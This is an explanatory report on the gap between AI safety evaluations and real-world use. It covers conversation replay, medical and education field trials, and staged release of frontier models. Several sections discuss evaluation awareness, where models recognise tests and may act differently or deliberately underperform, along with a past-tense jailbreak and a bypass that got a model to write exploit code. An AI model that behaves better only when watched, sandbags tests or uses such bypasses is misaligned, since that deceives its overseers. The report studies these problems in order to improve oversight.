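This result is promising, but the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger one might notice more. The runs also all came from one company's employees, and the researchers included only runs for which they had the full state of the code. Outside customers may use agents for quite different work.

### What outsiders can check

Williams and colleagues work for OpenAI, which makes the models, defines the misbehaviours and holds the data. They report unfavourable results, including the failure to beat the "no change" forecast. But nobody outside the company appears to have replicated the study, and a full replication would need private ChatGPT conversations.

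*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related method at Nubank, a digital bank, which tests its AI customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server set-up. They use imitations of any tools that could change an account, so they don't test the real back-end systems. Nubank's results support the general idea of simulation, but don't test OpenAI's accuracy figures.

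OpenAI also tried the method with data that outsiders can get. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by volunteers in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The estimates were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

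Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the errors were much larger for misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside evaluator who relied on WildChat would therefore have the same problem as the developer in the invented example, because the test would consist mostly of short conversations.

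Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies, with a GPT-5.4 model as the judge. Eleven of the models also appeared in Anthropic's results from Petri, a tool that invents high-stakes test conversations, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. This could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats helps predict its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll consider it equally possible that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as invented facts, in which case neither ranking would be much use for judging rare and serious failures.

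### Evaluation awareness

Even a test with the right mix of subjects can be unrepresentative if the model recognises that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness). The model might behave better because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills.

In one of several measures of test awareness, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The model labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each standard test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" often revealed that a transcript came from a test. The real conversations that the model mislabeled mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with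 schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unless prompted, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how someone was overseeing or grading it. These appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests (tests of deception, cheating and similar behaviour) but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

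The comparison shows why replaying real chats is useful, but testers still have to invent situations to test for rare and serious behaviour. Few real users, for example, give a chatbot the chance to sabotage its developer. Replay therefore works best for ordinary behaviour, but awareness of being tested was highest in the tests for deception and cheating.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers from LASR Labs, the University of Pennsylvania and UK AISI, provides independent evidence. The researchers gave 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real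 one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Models thus recognize tests well above chance and seem to be improving, though they do so less reliably than OpenAI's figures of nearly 100% suggest. The two studies used different tests, real conversations and scoring methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

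Li and colleagues also examined an earlier version of OpenAI's replay method and found that the models' judgements of how closely a conversation resembled real use depended partly on which company's model had written it. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. The effect remained after replacing the last reply, and after replacing the last nine messages. OpenAI replays its own models' conversations with its own newer models, so the effect may be small there. It could be more of a problem for an outsider who tests Claude or Gemini on WildChat conversations written by GPT-3.5.

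Neither set of recognition scores measures how much the models' behaviour changed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering its internal signals of being tested. Recognising a test can therefore affect behaviour, but the size of the effect in any particular test is usually unknown. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. The evaluator had results but could not tell what they implied about normal use.

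### Long conversations

Conversation length differs between tests and real use, and this difference has already caused concern in a real product. Longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure partly because they contain more replies. If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing in each reply, and the replies are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 4.9% chance of containing a failure (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). This is almost the 5% in the invented example, even though the model is no worse at the end of the conversation than at the start. The failure rate per reply, which Deployment Simulation reports, is therefore much lower than the rate per long conversation.

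A model may also become less safe as a conversation continues. OpenAI acknowledged this in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, after a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT. A press report, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, quotes the company's warning that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A test that consists of single messages would count the first response as a success without checking for the later one.

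Developers now test longer conversations. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Opus 5 did much worse in long conversations about self-harm than on single harmful requests. The two tests cover different subjects and use different standards, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, the single-request score would have been a poor predictor of how the model did in those conversations.

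*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's own tests. Some involve long conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. Others spread the warning signs over separate conversations, so that the last one looks harmless by itself. For these cases, OpenAI has a model write short safety notes that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. After OpenAI's updates, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In the tests with separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

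These are substantial gains, but the post doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and someone deciding whether the product is safe enough would need to know which. OpenAI also designed the conversations to be difficult, so even the full scores wouldn't show how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress.

Agents have a similar problem when they work for hours or days. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them for this helped. It recommends that tests match the mix and length of tasks in real use. Long tests cost more and are harder to fit into the days or weeks before a release.

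### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for the evaluation gap between test results and real use, only some of which concern the choice of inputs.

Many tests do not measure what they claim to. For instance, a model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly without having the skill the question is meant to test. Using more realistic subjects would not fix this if the format stayed the same.

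A good test score doesn't reliably predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap between the tasks that benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks they do reliably.

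The third is that testers can't foresee every way a system might fail. Deployment Simulation reduces this problem for common failures, because its conversations come from users, not a tester's imagination. It helps less with deliberate misuse, since attackers can look for wording that neither past users nor testers have tried. Researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. A test with only present-tense requests could measure the refusal rate for those accurately and still miss this weakness.

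## Sectors the tests did not sample

A hospital, school or bank considering Claude Opus 5 will find many tests of professional work in Anthropic's system card, but few that show what happens to patients, pupils or customers when people rely on the model for that work. If the tests missed a whole sector, that sector is part of the unsampled share of use, where the failure rate could be almost anything.

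### What the Opus 5 card tests, sector by sector

The table lists the tests in the card that come closest to each of six settings.

| Setting | Closest tests | Skill or harm? | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | HealthBench, HealthBench Professional | Mostly skill, with some grading of safety | What clinicians do with the answers, and how patients fare |
| Court or law firm | Legal Agent Benchmark | Skill | Harm to clients, and any use by judges |
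| Bank | OfficeQA, GDPval-AA | Skill with documents and figures | Lending decisions and customers' losses |
| School | Child safety tests | Harm, mainly sexual exploitation and abuse | Whether pupils learn, and whether marking is fair |
| Benefits office | Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) | Harm, in short invented passages | Wrongly refused or delayed claims |
| Defence ministry | Hacking tests | Skill that attackers could misuse | Errors in intelligence or planning work |

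HealthBench comes closest to covering both skill and harm. It has 5,000 conversations with patients, and a grader model checks each answer against criteria for safety, accuracy and communication written by doctors and other experts. Opus 5 scored 67.1%, or 57.8% after a correction for long answers. On HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations written by physicians, it scored 73.4%, or 59.8% after the correction. Anthropic gave the model no tools or special instructions in either test, so the scores measure written answers produced without access to a hospital's records, software or staff.

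The Legal Agent Benchmark tests only skill. The model gets a short request, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of emails, templates and other documents. Opus 5 met 93.74% of the grading criteria on average but met all of them in only 23.58% of the 1,235 tasks. A typical task has 56 criteria, so at that rate the model misses three or four. Neither score distinguishes lapses in style from a missed filing deadline, which a law firm would need to know. Opus 5 fully completed 11.7% of the tasks that Harvey, the benchmark's creator, keeps private.

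GDPval-AA is broader, with 220 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, an average of five tasks per occupation. Anthropic reports the result as a single rating based on comparisons with other models. A bank can't tell from that rating how the model did on banking tasks, or how often its work was bad enough to cost a customer money.

The card's harm tests are mostly organized by type of harm, such as self-harm, disordered eating and election manipulation, which can come up in any sector. A school and a clinic both benefit from a model that responds well to someone in distress. But the child safety tests wouldn't show whether a tutoring product teaches a child the wrong method. Claude.ai is also only for adults, and Anthropic requires businesses that serve minors to add safeguards, so pupils would use a version that a business has configured.

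BBQ provides only limited evidence of how Opus 5 would perform in a benefits office. When a passage contained the answer to a question, the model answered correctly 81.6% of the time, and some of its errors came from avoiding stereotypes. In one passage, a family on welfare skipped a parent–teacher conference while a well-off family attended. Asked which family ignored their children's education, the model replied that this could not be determined. That caution may be sensible in conversation, but it could be a fault in a tool that summarises case files if it made the model leave out facts. The benchmark can't measure how often this would happen with real files.

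The card has no section devoted to teaching, lending, benefit claims, policing or military use. This does not show that those uses went untested, because Anthropic may have run tests that it did not publish, and its customers may have run others.

### A hospital checks the developer's figures

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when someone repeats a developer's test where the model is used. The classic case, which predates today's chatbots, is a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sold the model, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

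Epic had reported that its model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it in 76% to 83% of random pairs. The Michigan researchers found that it did so in 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Of every 1,000 patients, about 66 developed sepsis. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged about 22 of them and missed the other 44. It also flagged about 159 patients who did not have sepsis, so only 12% of its alerts were correct, and staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

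Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. Epic and the researchers may also have defined the start of sepsis differently, which affects whether an alert counts as early. Neither point would have helped a hospital that relied on Epic's figures without doing its own check. If the model needs local tuning, its accuracy at a particular hospital is unknown until somebody measures it there.

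### Good medical answers, poor medical decisions

A randomised trial in Britain found that a chatbot can give good answers in a test and still be of little help to the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out, and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

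Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

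| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

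People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The first three rows show where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because participants left things out. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

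The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The models correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% when participants using them had scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

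That result is relevant to the long conversations in the Opus 5 card, where Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user. Anthropic was testing whether the model responded safely, not whether a patient reached the right diagnosis, so the trial doesn't directly undermine the model's scores. But a person in distress may leave out or misread things that a simulated user would not.

The trial's participants weren't ill and were paid a flat £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than someone with real symptoms. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. However, a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem in 2024, at least for naming conditions, so only another trial with people, not higher scores on medical exams, could show that the problem has gone away.

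### One tool, two studies

Results are more encouraging when the user is a clinician and the tool fits into the consultation. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o as they type. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one comes with advice. If the tool finds a serious problem, it shows a red alert that the clinician has to read before continuing.

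*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which ones had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer in every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about one fewer in every 14).

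OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. The doctors also judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study also gives a rare account of what testing before launch had missed. Penda's staff had used and attacked the tool extensively before they gave it to clinicians. When many clinicians used it at once, replies slowed so much that advice could arrive too late. Penda discovered this by watching clinicians work, and rewrote the software. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so even a correct warning was no use. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left only a slightly smaller share of the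 problems uncorrected than clinicians who did not. After Penda introduced coaching and feedback, the share fell among clinicians with the tool.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients recovered more often with nearly the same tool. They ran a randomised trial between April and July 2025 with 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, and counted treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts.

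| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore doesn't show that the tool reduces failures, though a modest benefit remains possible. Experts rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group, however.

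The trial was too small to settle the matter because failures were rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates, a simple trial needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients in each group, where p is the average of the two rates. The researchers' estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If the tool lowered the rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives about 11,000 patients per group, more than twice as many as the trial had. Assigning whole clinicians to each group, as this trial did, raises the number further.

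Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Testing the model's advice before launch could have measured how safe it was, but not how often clinicians would follow it, which matters as much to whether patients benefit.

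Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her catch a sign of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. An average over mostly minor illnesses, measured for two weeks, could miss a benefit like that or an equally rare harm.

### Better practice, worse exams

In education, the conflict between how well people perform with a model and the sector's goals is even clearer. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a version much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a tutoring version instructed to give hints that teachers had helped design, and not the answer, while a third group had no AI.

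During practice, pupils with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, probably because they had relied on the AI for answers. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

A developer that tested only whether the model solves school mathematics would have counted a correct solution as a success, but being given the solution can keep a pupil from practising. The two versions used the same underlying model, so a school could not have chosen between them using tests of the weights alone. The study measured learning in one subject at one school over a short period, so it doesn't establish that chatbots generally harm education.

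### Government and defence versions

Field studies like these are much harder to find for defence and intelligence work, even though developers sell models for it. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. Some agencies were already using the models, which Anthropic had built to refuse less often when working with classified material. Anthropic said they had been through the same safety testing as its other Claude models, but the announcement included no results.

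Anthropic says the government version of Claude was tested, but the public can't see the tests. The system card for a public Claude model is a poor substitute, because refusals are among the main things it measures and Anthropic deliberately changed how readily the government version refuses. The card's general tests would also provide little evidence of how often the model misreads an intelligence report.

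The agencies may have run such tests themselves. They have good reasons to keep the tasks secret, because publishing them could reveal what analysts work on or how to mislead their tools. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an agency tested a model thoroughly and classified the results or didn't test it at all. It would be wrong to report either case as "untested" or to assume that secret tests were good.

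Government institutes such as CAISI test models before release, but their published work mostly covers what an attacker could do with the model. A ministry that uses the same model to summarise reports is concerned with how often its staff will act on a mistake in a summary.

An agency could keep its tasks secret and still disclose which version of the model it tested, whether the testers were independent of the team that bought it, and whether its own staff used it under normal working conditions. Housing and benefits offices have a much weaker case for secrecy, because the people affected by their decisions usually have a right to challenge them.

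### What a sector test needs

If a benefits office wants a model to draft decisions on disability claims, a useful test would start with the office's own past claims, including those with badly scanned letters or missing forms. The languages tested also matter. Anthropic ran its main tests of single harmful requests to Opus 5 in seven languages, which did not include Spanish, Portuguese or Swahili.

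The caseworkers in the test should be the people who will use the tool, working with their usual caseload. A volunteer with an hour for each claim would probably catch errors that a busy caseworker would miss. The tool also has to run inside the office's own software. Penda's experience suggests that delays, badly timed alerts and working habits can matter as much as the quality of the advice.

A benefits office could begin testing without putting claimants at risk. Penda built a "shadow mode", in which AI Consult read the notes and logged its replies without showing them to the clinician. The office could do the same for a month and compare the model's drafts with caseworkers' decisions. This would reveal many of the model's errors, but not how caseworkers would respond to its drafts, so the office would still need a trial in which caseworkers use them.

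The office then needs to measure an outcome that matters to claimants. The quality of the draft is easy to grade, but wrongly refused claims cause the harm. Using another model to grade the results is cheaper than using experts, but it can overstate the tool's benefit. In the first Penda study, treatment errors fell by 22% when graded by GPT-4.1 and by 13% when graded by doctors.

Finally, the office needs to know what share of claims it wrongly refuses now. A rate of 3% with the tool would be better than a current rate of 4% but worse than one of 2%. By the same formula as for the Penda trial, detecting a fall from 4% to 3% takes about 5,400 claims in each group, while detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,200. A small office may never handle enough claims to detect the smaller improvement by itself, but several offices with the same tool and similar procedures could pool their results.

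### Who should run it

Developers have a good argument for leaving much of this testing to their customers. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee, and Anthropic doesn't process benefit claims or run hospital wards or classrooms. Even if it built a realistic test for one hospital, the next would have different software and patients. Epic took a similar view in its reply to the sepsis study, that a hospital needs to work on a model before anyone judges it.

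Customers can reply that they often lack the means to test a model themselves. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can't inspect its weights or training data, and it doesn't get the helpful-only version. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's permission. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose unflattering tests of Oracle's database in the 1980s led the company to introduce one. A hospital with such a contract could test a product but be unable to warn other hospitals about what it found.

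Penda shows that a clinic network can test its own tool well, but Penda is an unusual customer. It had kept electronic records since 2017, had its own quality team, and got money and a panel of doctors from OpenAI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that many organisations lack the capacity or resources to design their own assessments. A customer may also have a conflict of interest, since a manager who has just bought an expensive tool has little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't work.

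Kim and colleagues propose bringing in outside assessors who follow a standard procedure. They interview everyone involved with a system, from managers to the people it affects, and examine its data, models and test results. They then rate each stage against a list of good practices and recommend improvements. Kim and colleagues tried this on a tool that a government agency uses to allocate housing assistance and on one that a large company uses to label business documents. They also interviewed six experts. The researchers found early signs that the procedure can identify problems specific to a system.

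The procedure could help a benefits office that has no statisticians. But the evidence comes from two trials run by its designers, who don't claim to have shown that a better process leads to better outcomes. Outside assessors also depend on the developer and the customer for access to data.

Testing divides fairly naturally by who can observe a failure. If a model often gets drug doses wrong, the developer can discover this once for all its customers, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to repeat the test. But only the clinic can discover that its staff write their notes after the patient has left. Regulators in medicine, transport and finance already assign some of these duties by law. In other sectors, the contract can assign some of them by giving the customer the right to test the product and publish the findings, and by requiring the developer to supply results broken down by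 type of task. A bank could then start with the developer's results for financial work and spend its own money on measuring what happens to its customers.

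## Staged release: what each step can show

A developer can open access to a model in steps and watch what people do with it at each one, which provides some of the evidence that its tests lack. Staged release also limits the damage if the model turns out worse than expected, as long as the developer can still withdraw it.

### From employees to open weights

Developers sometimes skip steps or take two at once, but this is the usual order.

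| Step | Users | What the developer can observe | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | Nearly everything, including full logs of the model's work | Yes, though the weights still exist and someone could steal them |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer has chosen | Reports from people it knows, and whatever logs the contract allows | Yes, but partners keep what they have learned or built |
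| Limited preview | A restricted group of customers, such as those on a waiting list | Usage data and complaints, on a small scale | Yes, with some disruption |
| General access | Anyone who signs up | Usage data on a huge scale, but little about who the users are | Yes, if the model runs only on servers the developer controls, with a lot of disruption |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Almost nothing, apart from what people publish | No, because people keep their copies |

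Withdrawing a model stops new use of it but doesn't undo what people have already done with it. For example, someone who used it to write an attack program still has the program.

Internal use gives the developer the most detailed records, but only of a narrow range of work. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to simulate how GPT-6 Astra would behave, and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about coding agents, but it reveals little about how Astra responds to a teenager in distress, because OpenAI's engineers rarely have that kind of conversation with Codex.

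### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that came in four sizes. In February it released only the smallest, with 124 million weights, because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the next size in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI said the stages were meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and study the consequences of each release.

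In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was limited evidence about the largest model, because most people had only had access to smaller versions. OpenAI also couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers. And because every stage made weights public, OpenAI could withhold the next release but not withdraw an earlier one.

### Shadow deployment and canary release

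Companies that run online services use two other methods when they replace one version of a system with another. The first is shadow deployment, in which the company sends a copy of each live request to the new version and records its answer, but shows the user only the old version's answer. Penda's "shadow mode" in Nairobi worked in much the same way. The company learns how the new version handles current requests, how fast it is and whether it crashes under load, without exposing anyone to its mistakes. It doesn't learn how people would have reacted to the new version's answers. Agents are harder to test this way because the company has to block or simulate the new version's actions, or both versions might pay the same bill.

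In a canary release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users, usually chosen at random, who bear the risk of any problems with it. Comparing them with everyone else over the same days shows how people respond to the new version, such as how often they complain, repeat a question or give up on a task.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day. The old version fails in 0.10% of them and the new one in 0.15%. The formula used for the Penda trial assumes two groups of equal size, but here the comparison group is so large that the canary group needs only about half as many conversations:

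n = 8 × p(1 − p) / d² = 8 × 0.00125 × 0.99875 / 0.0005² ≈ 40,000

If the company sends 1% of its traffic to the new version, this takes four days. In that time the new version fails about 60 times, compared with about 6,000 if the company had released it to everyone.

### What staging assumes

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a paper on how AI changes software development, calls the decision to promote a new version a validation gate. The gate is statistically sound if the chance of accepting a version that falls short of the standard is below a limit set in advance, such as 5%. A staged release is a series of these gates. Passing one is a good reason to take the next step only if:

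- the early users resemble the later ones;
- somebody notices the failures and tells the developer;
- the configuration stays the same;
- the developer waits for the evidence, and would stop if it were bad.

A canary release largely satisfies the assumption about users because it picks them at random, but a programme for vetted partners does not. A bank's security team, for example, wants to find flaws in its own software and has no reason to disguise its requests. Its use of the model can show how good the model is at finding flaws, but not how well the safeguards resist someone with bad intentions. The team is also unlikely to discover problems outside its field. In its own tests before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. Months of use by security teams might never have revealed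 this.

A small stage can also miss rare failures. If n conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so 30,000 conversations with partners without a failure rule out only rates above about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a next stage a thousand times as large (30 million conversations) would produce about 3,000 failures, and one ten times as large would produce about 30. This is a good reason to take several small steps instead of one large one.

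These figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If users report only one failure in five, the 30,000 conversations count as only 6,000, and the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000. Failures are likely to be under-reported, because people don't complain about wrong answers they believe, and attackers who get past a safeguard keep quiet about it. The developer can search for failures itself, but only in the records it keeps. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, although it says the policy has "real costs" with customers.

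The configuration will probably also change, because developers often launch with strict safeguards and relax them later. If they do, a low rate of misuse in the first stage is evidence only about the strict version.

Waiting between stages is a useful test only if the developer has decided beforehand which results during the wait would stop the next release.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access only to certain government agencies, financial institutions and major software providers, to keep the model's hacking capabilities away from attackers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Project Glasswing, mentioned in the table, is Anthropic's programme for partners that defend critical software.

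| Date in 2026 | Release or change | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A few Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) and the public (Fable 5) |
| By 11 June | Anthropic changes Fable 5's safeguards against helping to build rival AI models | As before |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models | No customers |
| 26 June | The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations |
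| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an improved classifier | The public |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | More organisations in the US and abroad (Mythos 5.2) and the public (Fable 5.2) |

Between April and June, the weights, the safeguards and the users all changed. Mythos 5 was a new model, but it was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking tasks, so the partners' experience with Mythos Preview was probably a fair guide to its hacking ability. But the public release depended on Fable 5's new classifiers, and the partners could not have learned from Mythos Preview how well those classifiers resisted attack.

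Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

Three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

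The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model from a very large number of users within five hours. Withdrawing it from only some users is harder, because the developer has to identify them.

Anthropic disagreed that the finding justified a recall. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though its comparison with weaker models is relevant evidence. The government's reasoning is hard to assess because its letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details. The government could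 argue that Fable 5 was fit for the public only if its safeguards worked, so a bypass warranted a pause until someone had established how far it reached.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed beforehand which findings should send a model back a step. Anthropic has since begun drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
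- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily people can find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

Fable 5 was released again with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anything Anthropic had learned in June about how often the classifiers interrupted users was therefore already out of date. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards.

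By November the change had gone in the other direction. Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks than the previous version, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. This is good for users, but a clean record under the earlier classifiers can't show that the new ones still stop attackers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic did test these models for longer before release, with more evaluations, including some new kinds.

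The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI staged Astra's release by capability as well as by user. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections. The rollout began two days later (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI planned to give the advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue.

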